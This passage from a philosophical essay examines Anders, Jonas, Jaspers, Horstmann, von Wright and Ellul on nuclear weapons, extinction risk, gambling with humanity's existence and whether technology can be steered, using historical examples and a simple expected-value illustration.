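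Günther Anders's favourite exception to this failure was Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who flew ahead of the Hiroshima bomber and signalled that the way was clear. Eatherly later attempted suicide and staged robberies without taking the money. He and Anders exchanged letters from 1959 to 1961. Anders called him "innocently guilty" because he had helped without knowing what the bomb would do. *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, published in Compact, quotes a letter in which Anders asked how anyone was supposed to repent of 200,000 deaths. Others accused Eatherly of making up his remorse to get attention. If they were right, Anders lost his best example of an exception, but his account of everybody else would still hold.

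Anders did not think experts could solve this problem. In 1957 eighteen leading West German physicists opposed nuclear arms for their country's army, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told them that the matter was outside their field. Anders replied that nobody is specially competent to judge whether humanity should exist, and that citizens who "meddle" in the question are dealing with their own affairs.

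A Marxist critic might say that talk of "we" excuses the actual builders. Dawsey (2026) makes a version of this objection in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, asking what became of capital and class in a theory that blames a general human failing. Anders partly anticipated the objection in the 1956 essay, where he warned that the phrase "suicide of humanity" gives an excellent alibi to the few who really control the bomb. He said less about who profits from it, although in the second volume he accuses American arms makers of inventing figures on Soviet weapons to create demand.

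### Promethean shame

In 1942 Anders visited a technology exhibition in California with a friend. Whenever a complicated machine started up, the friend lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. In the diary entry that Pollman quotes, Anders concluded that the man was ashamed of his clumsy hands beside such precise machines. He called this feeling Promethean shame, in which people compare themselves with their products, find themselves inferior and wish they were as good.

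Anders thought people envied machines for their speed and strength, but were also ashamed of having been born rather than designed, because a design can be corrected. He thought assembly-line workers learned to treat the body as the faulty part, and he saw attempts to re-engineer people to suit machines as the same shame put into practice.

One gesture in a museum proves little, since visitors put their hands behind their backs for many reasons. The idea is more useful when applied to judgement. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, retells Anders's story of a computer that calculated whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The computer could handle only what could be expressed in numbers, so dead people and ruined countries were entered as profit and loss. Whether or not it happened that way, the story connects shame to the bomb, because people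 who consider their own judgement inferior to a machine's will gladly hand over a decision they cannot bear to imagine.

### Why progress has no room for an ending

Anders also blamed the habit of believing in automatic progress, which leads people to expect each state of affairs to give way to a better one, without end. He argued in 1956 that generations raised on this belief had lost the idea of an end and could imagine setbacks only as delays.

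Anders pointed out that the bomb breaks the usual series of product improvements, because an arsenal that can already kill everyone cannot usefully become deadlier. Engineers who worked on "clean" bombs were in fact improving a product by reducing its effect. Anders was just as hard on hopeful people on his own side. The Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch taught that real human history had "not yet" begun, and Anders thought this faith had kept Bloch from facing Hiroshima at all.

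Anders believed that humanity's last age began in 1945, however long it might go on. Disarmament could not end it, because people would still know how to make the bomb. He compared the bomb's blueprints to Plato's ideas, which outlast every physical copy. The goal therefore had to be never to use the bomb, even though people would always be able to.

Belief in progress seems less important now than it did to him. Films and novels about the end of the world have been popular for decades, but their audiences live much as before. Picturing the end evidently does not make people act to prevent it. That fits the rest of his theory quite well, but it suggests that belief in progress was never the main obstacle.

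### Why having the bomb is a way of using it

Anders thought that owning nuclear weapons was already a way of using them, and that the usual defence of an arsenal, that its owners keep it so as never to use it, was therefore confused. A state that owns the bomb threatens every state within reach, whether or not anyone says so, and the others change what they do as a result. Similarly, a robber who points a gun at a cashier has used the gun even if he never fires. Ursitti reports Anders's formula for this as *habere = adhibere* (to have is to deploy).

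Anders also denied that the bomb was a weapon, because a weapon is a means, and a means makes sense only if its end survives it. A nuclear war would destroy whatever the bomb's owners had hoped to protect. This argument holds for the all-out exchange he had in mind, but not for dropping a single bomb on an enemy without nuclear weapons, which the United States did twice and survived.

In the second volume, Anders turned the point into a law of technology. He wrote that what can be made must be made, and that people will use whatever they have made. The obvious counterexample is the gas shells that Europe's armies left unused in the Second World War. Anders dismissed this in a footnote, saying that gas had proved unusable only because it endangered the side releasing it. But the same danger might restrain a nuclear power. If he answers that the threat already counts as use, then every weapon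 an enemy knows about counts as used, and no counterexample can refute the law. The robber example shows that possessing a weapon does harm now, but not that anyone will fire it.

### Exercising the imagination

Anders's remedy was to practise imagining and feeling more. He thought that faculties differ in how far they stretch, and that nobody knows the limit of imagination or feeling without trying to exceed it. He told his readers to make "Atom" their first thought on waking, and then to think of the people the bomb could reach, including the unborn, whom he called neighbours in time. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* compares this with the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits.

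Anders expected people to fail most of the time when they tried to imagine the effects of their actions. He considered the failure useful because it at least shows them that an action is beyond their imagination and makes them warier of starting it. This is the most defensible part of his remedy, since it requires no superhuman feeling and provides a rule that even people with little imagination can follow.

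Anders wanted people to examine their tools as well as their motives. An official in the atomic programme who examined only his motives would probably find nothing very wicked. Anders therefore adapted Kant's moral law to equipment, arguing that people should have only those things whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own. The built-in principle of a hydrogen bomb is that it does not matter whom it kills, and few officials would adopt that principle.

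The experiments give him limited encouragement. Small and her colleagues also told some participants that people tend to care more about one named victim than about statistics. This narrowed the gap, but mainly because those participants gave less to the named child. They gave hardly any more to the anonymous millions. Showing people two cases side by side worked better, and that depends more on a well-designed form than on a greater capacity to feel.

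### Exaggeration, fear and the long peace

Anders admitted that he exaggerated. He argued that some things are invisible at their natural size, so a writer has to enlarge them, as a microscope does. That is a fair defence of his description of a man hiding his hands, but it fails for claims about the size of a danger, because the size is what is in dispute. In *Ten theses on Chernobyl* (1986), he wrote that a single reactor accident might turn the rest of the Earth into one immense Hiroshima. A group of United Nations agencies later estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. In 1956, too, nobody had shown that the existing bombs could kill all of humanity. His argument about the gap does not depend on these claims, since a hundred thousand deaths are already too many to feel.

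Another worry is that frightened people freeze. Anders thought that his contemporaries feared too little, and he told them to have the courage to be afraid. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) renders his instruction as "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself." He wanted a fear on behalf of the whole world that would drive people into the streets and not under the bed. (Hans Jonas later gave fear a central place in ethics, and Grelz, in the journal *Existenz*, considers whether he took the idea from Anders.) *Appealing to Fear*, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), pooled 127 papers and found that frightening messages modestly changed what people intended and did, and worked better when they also told people what to do. Many of the messages concerned health, where a person can stop smoking or see a doctor. Anders had no comparable instruction for someone worried about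 a missile.

Fear can also lead to violence, and it led Anders to defend it. After Chernobyl he mocked protesters who brought flowers or formed human chains, and called for the obstruction of anyone able to order a nuclear attack. A year later he defended violence against such people as self-defence. His own theory contains the best argument against this. If the division of labour produces the danger, and the official at his desk intends nothing wicked, then attacking that official removes one replaceable person and leaves the organisation running. It also makes the remaining officials fear the public more than the bomb.

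The strongest evidence against Anders is that no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. He answered early on that a threat is sometimes enough, but that nobody has ever made a product whose whole use is never to be used. The arithmetic partly supports him. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the seventy-seven years since the first Soviet test would be about 46%, so the long peace is compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable. At 5% a year, the chance would be only about 2%. The record therefore counts heavily against the near certainty of nuclear war that he often expressed.

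Anders had a better argument against those who said that only the bomb kept totalitarianism away. He replied in 1959 that political systems change, but a nuclear war could rule out any further change. The Soviet Union did dissolve, shortly before he died.

Deterrence poses a harder problem for Anders's theory, because it works only if leaders are afraid, and Anders held that they were unable to be. He could reply that a leader needs only enough imagination to fear for his own capital, which is far less than grasping the end of humanity requires. But then that little imagination has been enough so far, and future safety depends on whether every leader with a bomb will have it on every day of a crisis.

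## Why must humanity continue, and what may be risked?

Anders mostly assumed that humanity should continue. Hans Jonas, who had studied under Heidegger alongside him, thought this belief needed a reason that did not depend on religion. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he concluded that people have a duty to keep human beings in the world and may not gamble with humanity's existence for the sake of any improvement, however large or likely. The philosopher Karl Jaspers disagreed because he thought freedom might be worth the risk of extinction. Ulrich Horstmann, a literary scholar, recommended extinction, and Georg Henrik von Wright reportedly did not find the prospect very disturbing.

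Jonas left Germany in 1933 and later fought in the British Army's Jewish Brigade. The Nazis murdered his mother at Auschwitz. He eventually taught in New York, but he wrote this book in German because he was in his seventies and writing in English took him longer. It came out in 1979 and helped inspire the precautionary principle in European law. According to Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, the book drew a strong response in Germany, where environmental campaigners treated it as a standard work and read it selectively.

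### Power that outruns foresight

Jonas had worked out his starting point seven years earlier in a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). It quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at people for crossing the sea, snaring birds and ploughing the earth year after year. The earth in the chorus is a goddess who never tires. People could not do her lasting harm, so they needed no ethics for dealing with nature. Morality concerned neighbours, and nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant act. Kant even thought that an ordinary person with no knowledge of science could always work out the right thing to do.

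Jonas argued that modern technology has ended this arrangement. Its effects spread across the planet and accumulate, and many are irreversible, so each generation faces conditions for which past experience is no guide. People therefore have a duty to know what their actions will lead to, but their power to act grows faster than their power to predict. Huzar had noticed the same mismatch in 1855 and called for permits. Jonas concluded that not knowing an action's final consequences is itself a moral reason to hold back.

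Jonas overstated how harmless people were in the past. Stone Age hunters probably helped to exterminate the mammoth, and early settlers stripped whole islands of their forests. But none of these people could have ended humanity, and his argument depends only on that difference between past and present.

### A duty that nobody can claim

Jonas thought Kant's ethics could not deal with this new power. Kant asked whether a person could will, without contradicting himself, that everyone should act as he does. But there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity will end, or in choosing happiness now even if it means nobody will exist later. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also put it more plainly as "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."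 He addressed it to governments more than to individuals, and it does not oblige any particular person to have children.

It is hard to say to whom people owe this duty. Someone who does not exist has no rights, including any right to be born, so Jonas could not derive the duty from the claims of future people. He also had a practical reason not to rely on their claims. If technology turned our descendants into contented creatures who could no longer take responsibility for anything, they would not complain. Jonas argued, in a line that Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes, that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation".

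Jonas's imperative contains the word "genuine" because he wanted to protect both the existence of human beings and whatever makes them human, though he ranked existence first. During the Hitler years he had often heard refugee couples say that nobody should bring children into such a world. He thought they wrongly made humanity's existence depend on good conditions. In his view, humanity must exist, so people ought to secure good conditions for it.

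However, the word "genuine" is unclear. Theis complains that Jonas repeatedly writes of the "true" human being but never gives more than an outline of what he means. Without a definition, almost any deep change can look like a loss of humanity. In the 1972 lecture, Jonas worried about drugs that would make schoolchildren want to learn, and about longer lives. He pointed out that if people abolished death, they would also have to abolish birth, and the world would lose everyone who sees it for the first time. That would be a serious loss, but it is hardly the same kind of thing as extinction, and a rule that permits no gambling at all needs a clear definition of what may not be gambled.

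### Fear as a way of finding out

Jonas thought people discover what they value only when they see it threatened, much as they give little thought to health until they fall ill. He called this way of finding out what matters to them the heuristics of fear. The University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, a sheet of excerpts for students, gives his reasoning in German: we know what is at stake only when we know that it is at stake.

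Under Jonas's method, people must work out a technology's distant effects in detail, using well-informed thought experiments, and then let those effects move them, even though they will fall on strangers. Anders expected most people to fail at this effort of imagination. Jonas himself said in 1972 that fear works only for dangers close enough to hit us. By 1979 he argued that people who do not feel fear about distant dangers have a duty to cultivate it.

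Fear can reveal what people care about, but not how likely they are to lose it. It also reveals values that few would want to defend, since people fear losing their privileges too. Jonas's method is therefore reasonable for listing dangers but poor for ranking them.

Hans Jonas defended people who raise the alarm. He wrote that they prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be very unjust to mock them afterwards because things turned out well. That is fair when the warning worked, but things also turn out well after a false alarm. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether anybody acted on the warning.

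### Why the bad prognosis wins

A government considering a new technology will usually hear both hopeful and alarming forecasts from competent people. Jonas's rule is to give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of salvation whenever so much is at stake.

He gave three reasons. First, large undertakings can fail in many ways and succeed in only a few. Evolution can tolerate many failures because it moves in tiny steps, but technology takes giant steps and can tolerate few. Second, developments gather momentum, so people have much less freedom to choose later than they had at the start. Third, people could lose the human capacity to judge what is true and good, which they would need to correct the mistake.

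The argument about momentum is probably the strongest, because it explains why we may not be able to wait and see how things go. The argument about hits and misses is weaker, since most failed technologies, such as the airship, do no lasting harm.

Jonas accepted that everyone's actions put other people's interests at risk, and that life would be impossible otherwise. He thought a statesman may even stake everything his country has in a war to save it from something unbearable, but that nobody may stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole". He considered an individual's right to suicide open to discussion, but held that humanity has no such right.

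At the end of his discussion of wagers in *Pryntsyp vidpovidalnosti*, the Ukrainian translation of his book, Jonas explained the rule by comparing it with arguments by Descartes and Pascal. Descartes wanted certainty and treated whatever he could doubt as if it were false, whereas Jonas wanted a decision and treated a doubtful but seriously possible catastrophe as if it were certain. Pascal argued that a person who bets on God risks a few brief pleasures for the chance of eternal bliss. Jonas objected that even a brief existence is infinitely more than nothing, so someone who gives it up for an eternity that may not exist can also lose infinitely much. The same objection applies to anyone who would risk present humanity for a magnificent future.

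### A gamble that looks good on average

A small example shows how far this departs from ordinary reasoning about risk. Let the future be worth 100 if people leave things as they are. A new technology has a 99% chance of making it worth 200 and a 1% chance of killing everyone, which makes it worth 0. The expected value, meaning each result multiplied by its probability and then added up, is

0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 0 = 198.

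That is almost double the value of doing nothing, so a person who goes by expected value will build the technology. That person will accept any risk of extinction below 50%, because (1 − *p*) × 200 is greater than 100 until *p* reaches one half. Jonas's rule forbids the project even at a 1% risk, because the world was already bearable and nobody may risk humanity to improve it.

Jonas's rule looks better when the gamble is repeated, though many people will find it too strict for a single gamble, particularly if the risk is one in a million instead of 1%. Suppose each success leads to another project that doubles the value of the future at a 1% risk of ending it. Each project multiplies the expected value by 1.98, so someone who goes by expected value never stops. After 100 projects humanity has about a 37% chance of still existing, and after 500 it has less than 1%. The expected value remains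 enormous only because the few futures in which humanity survives would be worth so much. Jonas did not make this calculation, but it supports his view that technology tends to turn one gamble into a series.

Someone could refuse the series without accepting Jonas's rule, by counting extinction as much worse than zero. If extinction counts as −10,000, the first project has an expected value of 98, slightly less than that of doing nothing. This rule is less rigid than Jonas's, because a large enough gain can still outweigh a small enough risk. Jonas would have rejected it, because he did not think any gain could justify risking humanity's existence.

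### When doing nothing is also a gamble

People often can't play safe by declining to act, though Jonas's rule seems to assume they always can. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic fertiliser, so abandoning it would kill more people than most inventions could. A natural pandemic or an asteroid might also do great damage to a society too cautious to develop the means of stopping it. If inaction also has a bad prognosis, the rule appears to forbid both acting and not acting.

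His best reply starts from the book's distinction between averting the greatest evil and bringing about the greatest good. In a passage on the University of Vienna sheet, he writes that only averting the greatest evil can justify staking everything other people have. He adds that this excludes the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have, not to rescue it.

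Jonas meant this exception for statesmen acting for a country, and he kept the ban on staking humanity itself. But if every option carries some risk of extinction, nobody can fully obey the ban, and the closest anyone can come is to choose the option with the lowest risk. Suppose that doing nothing carries a 2% risk of extinction and a new technology would cut this to 1%, counting its own dangers. On this reading, people should build it because it lowers the risk, whether or not it would also make them richer. The earlier project remains forbidden because it added a risk where there had been none.

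This version of the rule makes sense, but it lets people accept a risk of extinction only to reduce another such risk, so even a tiny reduction in the danger would justify almost any sacrifice of comfort. Jonas partly accepted this, and warned that his ethics might demand more sacrifice than any earlier attempt to improve human life. In a 1969 essay on medical experiments, he had already written that society could survive slower progress against disease, however terrible that was for the patients. Patients could reasonably question his authority to make that judgment.

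The other difficulty is that almost anyone can describe a gamble as a rescue. The makers of a weapon say it will prevent war, and the makers of a dangerous machine say somebody worse will build it first. Jonas's distinction helps only if those who claim to be rescuing humanity have to show that the danger is real and that their remedy is safer. Otherwise every project can cite pressure from competitors as an emergency.

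### From purposes to the newborn child

None of this explains why humanity should exist at all. In 1972 Jonas admitted that he was stuck on this question, because modern science had removed any idea of value from nature and then from human beings. He tried to answer it in his 1979 book, and Theis reconstructs his argument step by step.

Jonas begins with a hammer, whose purpose lies in the person who made or uses it. The same is true of a clock, Berdyaev's earlier example of a thing whose purpose comes from outside it. A cat waiting for a mouse has no plan in the human sense, but its behaviour is directed at something that matters to it, and that direction comes from the way its own body works. Jonas then argues that nature is continuous, so if conscious striving evolved from simpler life, something of the same kind must have been present in nature all along.

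Jonas then moves from purposes to values. A being with purposes can succeed or fail, and success is good for it while failure is bad. Jonas claims that the capacity to have purposes is also good in itself, and that a world with it is infinitely better than a world without it. Human beings have this capacity most fully, because only they can take responsibility for other things. Responsibility remains possible only while there are people to bear it, so the first duty of those alive is to make sure that others come after them.

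Several of these steps are doubtful. Purposes may have emerged without having existed in some faint form from the start, just as water is wet although no single molecule of it is. Theis finds it senseless to speak of purpose in bare matter, and thinks the move from purposes to a good in itself remains unclear. A tapeworm has purposes, and feeding is good for it, but its host has no obligation to feed it.

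Jonas's argument depends mostly on the claim that purpose is infinitely better than its absence, and he was open about how little supports that claim. He called it intuitively certain, but conceded in a footnote that it exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives.

Jonas argued that a newborn child, merely by breathing, places a duty on the people around it to look after it, and he thought no theory could explain this away. Philosophers since Hume have held that no statement about what is the case can by itself establish what anyone ought to do. Jonas answered that in a newborn child fact and obligation coincide, and that anyone who looks will see it.

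The newborn child is a powerful example, though a follower of Hume can say that the obligation comes from what we already believe about helpless creatures. The example also proves less than Jonas needs, because the child already exists, whereas the duty to continue humanity is a duty to people who do not. It shows that people must care for any children there are, but leaves open whether there must be children. Jonas saw this himself, and wrote that the duty to one's children is different from the duty to have descendants at all.

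A reader who rejects Jonas's metaphysics can still accept much of his rule against gambling with humanity's existence. Almost everyone alive would object to dying in somebody else's experiment, nobody has asked for their consent, and a mistake would be permanent. These reasons are enough to rule out most gambles with extinction, but not a peaceful, unanimous decision by humanity to have no more children, which Jonas would have considered a crime.

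### The torpedo that wants nothing

Jonas had been thinking about purposes since at least 1953, when he published a critique of cybernetics. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had argued that a machine behaves purposefully if it uses feedback to steer towards a goal. Their example was a torpedo that senses its target and corrects its course. By this definition, such a torpedo differs from a cat only in complexity.

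Jonas replied that the three men had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the sailors who fired it, but hitting or missing makes no difference to the torpedo itself. An animal's senses and muscles might be compared with the torpedo's detector and rudder, but an animal also has needs. It must keep taking in food and air or it will die, whereas a machine can be switched off for a year and still exist. The animal therefore has something to lose, and Jonas thought that wanting and fearing come from having to keep itself alive.

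If machines do lack needs, the argument is a good one about what it is like to have a purpose. It offers little reassurance about what machines can do, since the torpedo sinks the ship whether or not it has a purpose. The argument would also need revising for a machine that had to obtain its own energy and repair itself to survive, because Jonas's test is whether something has needs, not whether it is made of flesh.

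Jonas's view of machines implies that human extinction would be a great loss even if cleverer machines carried on our work. Those machines would be tools with no one to use them. They might go on producing things forever, but nothing they did would matter to anyone.

### Jaspers on the bomb and total rule

Jonas had little faith in democracy to protect the future. He pointed out in 1972 that "the non-existent has no lobby", and in the book he considered whether a communist dictatorship might be better at imposing sacrifices. He saw some advantages in theory, but according to the Claremont Review of Books, he found that real communist governments were as devoted to technology as anyone else.

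Karl Jaspers (1883–1969) would not have considered dictatorship so calmly. He was a psychiatrist who became one of Germany's leading philosophers. The Nazis removed him from his chair at Heidelberg because his wife was Jewish, and the couple expected deportation until American troops arrived in 1945. In *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen* (1958), published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, he argued that the atomic bomb could end human life, and that worldwide totalitarian rule was a threat of the same order because it could take away everything that makes life worth living.

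Jaspers concluded that people may risk their lives, and even everyone's, for the sake of a life worth living. He refused to promise that survival would always come first, because an enemy who could count on that promise could get its way by threatening nuclear war. He did not recommend such a war. He hoped that fear of both extinction and a life not worth living would change how people think and act. Without that change, he expected treaties and weapons to fail.

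Jaspers's dilemma is the most serious challenge to Jonas from someone who cared about the human future. Jonas forbade people to risk either the existence or the essence of humanity, but Jaspers described a situation in which protecting one endangers the other. Since Jonas ranked existence first, he would have to choose the dictatorship.

Anders's point from 1959, that a tyranny can end but extinction cannot, supports that choice, and the historical record favours him. Nazi rule lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle Stalin's terror before Jaspers's book came out. Jaspers could answer that both regimes had free countries outside them, and that a world state with modern surveillance would not. That is a fair point, and it makes permanent tyranny an existential risk in its own right. But his argument holds only if the tyranny would never end and living under it would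 be as bad as nobody living at all. Jaspers was sure of neither, and most people under terrible regimes have gone on wanting to live.

### Horstmann's case for extinction

In 1983, while hundreds of thousands of West Germans marched against new American missiles, Ulrich Horstmann published *Das Untier* ("The Beast"). He taught English literature at Münster, and the beast of the title is man. Horstmann argued that the peace movement had its view of nuclear weapons backwards. In his view, human history was one long slaughter, the species had been arming for its own destruction from the beginning, and nuclear weapons at last gave it the means to finish. He called his outlook "anthropofugal", meaning that it flees the human point of view to look at humanity from a distance.

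Horstmann argued that living things suffer, that people cause much of this suffering, and that stones feel nothing, so he wanted the Earth to become as bare as the moon. Near the end he writes that the beast, his term for humanity, humbly awaits a "double death", the loss of both its body and every memory that it existed.

Some critics read the book as bitter satire because its deadpan praise of the arms race recalls Swift's proposal to eat the children of the poor. Horstmann kept the same tone in later books, which is evidence against that reading but not proof. He won the Kleist Prize, a leading German literary award, in 1988.

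Taken literally, Horstmann's argument fails even by its own standard. A nuclear war would cause more suffering in a few weeks than any other event in history, and it would probably leave survivors, who would start killing one another again, with less medical care. Many animals would also survive. Horstmann's remedy would work only if the war killed everything at once, and nobody had weapons that could do that. It is a reckless gamble because the most likely result is the one he most wanted to avoid. He also counted the pain in people's lives but gave almost no weight to most people's wish to go on living.

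Horstmann's more basic disagreement with Jonas is harder to settle. Jonas relied on a spontaneous preference for a world with purposes over one without them. Horstmann claimed the opposite preference, and Jonas had already admitted that both alternatives are logically possible. An appeal to what everyone feels cannot persuade someone who says he doesn't feel it, and can only show how few people would agree with him.

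### Von Wright and the cosmic view

Georg Henrik von Wright, a logician from Helsinki who succeeded Ludwig Wittgenstein in his chair at Cambridge in 1948, wrote essays in Swedish about science and civilisation in later life. Around the time of *Myten om framsteget* ("The Myth of Progress", 1993), he said that he did not find it unrealistic to think that humanity was approaching its end as a zoological species, though he neither feared extinction as Jonas did nor wished for it.

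He reportedly added that this thought did not especially disturb him. Humanity was certain to die out eventually, he said, and on a cosmic scale it hardly mattered whether that took a few centuries or hundreds of thousands of years. He thought one might even see a kind of natural justice in humanity's extinction, given how many other species people have exterminated.

The argument from the cosmic scale would also make murder trivial, because on that scale it hardly matters whether someone is killed today or dies in bed forty years later. People judge such things by the years lost, and by that measure a species that dies out a hundred thousand years early loses several thousand generations. The argument that extinction would be just has a similar flaw. Most of the people whom extinction would kill or prevent from existing had no part in wiping out other species, and human extinction would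 not bring back the great auk.

Despite his pessimism, von Wright protested publicly against the Vietnam War and spent years warning Finns and Swedes about the environment. He called his pessimism provocative, and presumably he hoped it would prompt people to act.

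## Can technology be steered or stopped?

In *The Technological Society* (1954), Jacques Ellul argued that modern methods develop by a logic of their own and that neither governments nor moralists can redirect them. He was trying to explain the momentum of technical development that Jonas would warn about twenty-five years later. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck thought scientists could at least stop contributing, and in 1970 he gave up research himself. History supports Ellul only in part, since people have abandoned a fair number of technologies, though seldom one that they depended on and could not replace.

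Ellul taught the history of institutions at Bordeaux. The Vichy government had dismissed him from an earlier post in 1940, and he spent the occupation farming and helping the Resistance. His book came out in the same year as Martin Heidegger's lecture on technology and attracted little notice in France. (The American translation of 1964 found a devoted reader in Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, through whom some of its ideas reached the programmer Bill Joy.)

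### More than machines

Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Machines are only one part of it. Bookkeeping, propaganda, vocational guidance and the training of athletes also count, because in each people look for the best means to a fixed result.

He even counted magic as a technique, since a spell is a set procedure for getting something out of the gods. He argued that technique advances where people can compare results, as when they see that one axe cuts better than another. Magic never progressed because when a spell failed, nobody could tell whether the spell was useless or the magician incompetent, so people had no reason to replace it.

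### How the choice disappears

Ellul argued that once engineers have measured two methods and found one more efficient, nobody really chooses between them, any more than a person chooses whether four is greater than three. Similarly, he said, a surgeon who becomes able to perform a previously impossible operation will perform it. He called this the automatism of technical choice.

The weakest step in Ellul's argument is his claim that the best technique is chosen as automatically as four is recognised to be greater than three. Whether a car is better than a train depends on whether one counts minutes, money or deaths, and somebody has to pick the measure. Ellul's best defence is that people tend to pick whatever they can measure easily, so they give travel time more weight than peace and quiet before any discussion begins. That is often true, but it is a habit that people can change.

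Ellul argued that each advance makes others possible. The internal combustion engine led to the car and the submarine, and thousands of people who never met made small improvements to all of them. He concluded that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it grows geometrically. Counting the ways methods can be paired shows why progress might speed up. Ten methods can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of methods roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Nobody has to plan this acceleration, although most of the pairs are useless and growth of this kind is slower than geometric growth.

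Techniques also depend on one another. Ellul's example is the English textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they ran short of yarn. Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Cartwright built a power loom to use it up. Each invention solved a problem that the previous one had created. Factories on this scale needed railways, banks and large towns, and the towns needed police. The police could be sure of catching every criminal only if they watched everybody. On Ellul's account, a reformer therefore can't keep the railways and drop the surveillance, because the good and bad parts of technology are inseparable.

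Nobody can foresee every effect of a new method, so moral judgement comes only after the effects are plain and people have built their working lives around the method. Ellul thought experts would then treat any moral objection as a technical problem and solve it with more technique. He quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Anders later stated much the same idea as a law.

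Together, these steps are what Ellul meant by calling technique autonomous. He often writes as if technique were an agent, which makes the claim sound more mystical than it has to be. Competition can explain most of what he describes, since a mill owner who refused the power loom lost his customers. Ellul would not have accepted competition between firms as the whole explanation, because he thought Soviet planners, who had no rival firms, were pursuing the same efficiency as American managers. But the planners were competing with America, so the example does not show whether competition or technique itself drove them.

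### Computers as the missing link

In *The Technological System* (1977), Ellul argued that the separate techniques had become a single system, and that computers had completed it. Railways, air traffic, telephones, power stations and banks, he wrote, had each grown too complicated for clerks to coordinate. Computers, without needing to be intelligent, let these networks exchange information directly, so that a change in one produces adjustments in the others.

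The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows what he had in mind. The security company sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and within hours airlines were cancelling flights and hospitals were postponing operations. In 1954 airlines and hospitals had hardly any equipment in common that could have failed at the same time.

Ellul also thought the system lacked the kind of feedback a thermostat provides when it turns down the heat in a room that gets too hot. When industry pollutes a river, people usually leave the source of the pollution running and build a treatment plant downstream, which needs its own power and chemicals. He thought real correction would have to come from people outside the system, but he doubted that many were left, because schools and employers had taught nearly everyone to judge by its standards.

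### What kind of end he feared

Ellul mainly feared the end of human freedom. He expected people to live on, probably in comfort, while advertising, entertainment and psychology adjusted them to whatever the system required. His closing chapter reviews forecasts for the year 2000 by American and Soviet scientists, published in the weekly *L'Express*. The scientists expected an abundance of everything, along with control over human reproduction and emotions. Ellul was struck less by the forecasts than by the scientists' failure to ask what any of it was for, or to notice that only a dictatorship could carry it out.

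Physical destruction plays little part in Ellul's forecast. In his foreword to the American edition, he lists a general war among the events that would prove the forecast wrong, because conditions afterward, if anyone survived, would be so different that the technological society would no longer exist. He thus saw nuclear war as an interruption of the catastrophe he was describing, while Anders saw the bomb itself as the catastrophe.

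Ellul's argument gives no direct reason to expect extinction, but it is indirectly relevant. If people can't refuse an efficient method, they can't refuse one that is also lethal. The argument's relevance to extinction therefore depends on whether people really are unable to refuse efficient methods.

### Technologies that people gave up

Ellul himself argued that the Greeks of the fifth century BC could have put their science to practical use but chose not to. In his account, they despised material needs, distrusted power and prized self-control, and Archimedes supposedly wanted his machine destroyed once it had confirmed his calculations. Ellul called this refusal an "apex of civilization and intelligence".

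Ancient Greece is a poor example of a society choosing to restrain technology. Ellul concedes that the Greeks may have been unable as well as unwilling to develop it, and that they looked down on manual labour because slaves did it. Owning slaves also made it easier to do without new technology. The Greeks did not show the same restraint in war, since the ruler of Syracuse was already paying craftsmen to develop catapults around 399 BC. Even if Ellul was right about the Greeks, he thought nothing could hold technique back in Europe by the eighteenth century, because the population was growing, inventions had accumulated over a long time, and old social groups and taboos were dissolving.

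Modern cases are a better test of Ellul's theory, and some fit it well. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 because it burned too much fuel for too few passengers, and they kept flying slower, more efficient aircraft. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. This is the kind of feedback Ellul said was missing. But manufacturers already had substitutes in view, and some of these turned out to heat the climate, so governments had to negotiate again in 2016. The case therefore also clearly illustrates Ellul's idea of one technique repairing the damage of another.

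Biological weapons are harder to classify. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most states signed a ban in 1972. Ellul would probably say what Anders said about gas, that such weapons also endanger the side using them. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly enlarged its programme, which suggests that its generals thought the weapons useful despite that danger.

Germany shut its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, although they still worked and the country was still burning coal. Nuclear power had supplied more than a fifth of German electricity in 2010, so voters and politicians got rid of a technology that people depended on. Ellul could fairly answer that Germany swapped one source of power for others without reducing its demand for power, and that China went on building reactors. But he would then be claiming only that nobody can refuse all techniques everywhere,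 which is much easier to defend and much less frightening than the claim that nobody can refuse a technique.

The ban on selling kidneys may be the clearest counterexample to Ellul. Nearly every country has one, although many economists think that payment would increase the supply and thousands of patients die every year while waiting. The ban is probably inefficient when measured by lives saved, the measure transplant surgeons use, but it has lasted for decades because people find the trade repugnant. Ellul would point out that doctors have responded with other techniques, such as computer programs that match pairs of donors and kidneys from pigs. But those techniques did not save the patients who died in the meantime, and moral judgement did not come too late to stop the trade.

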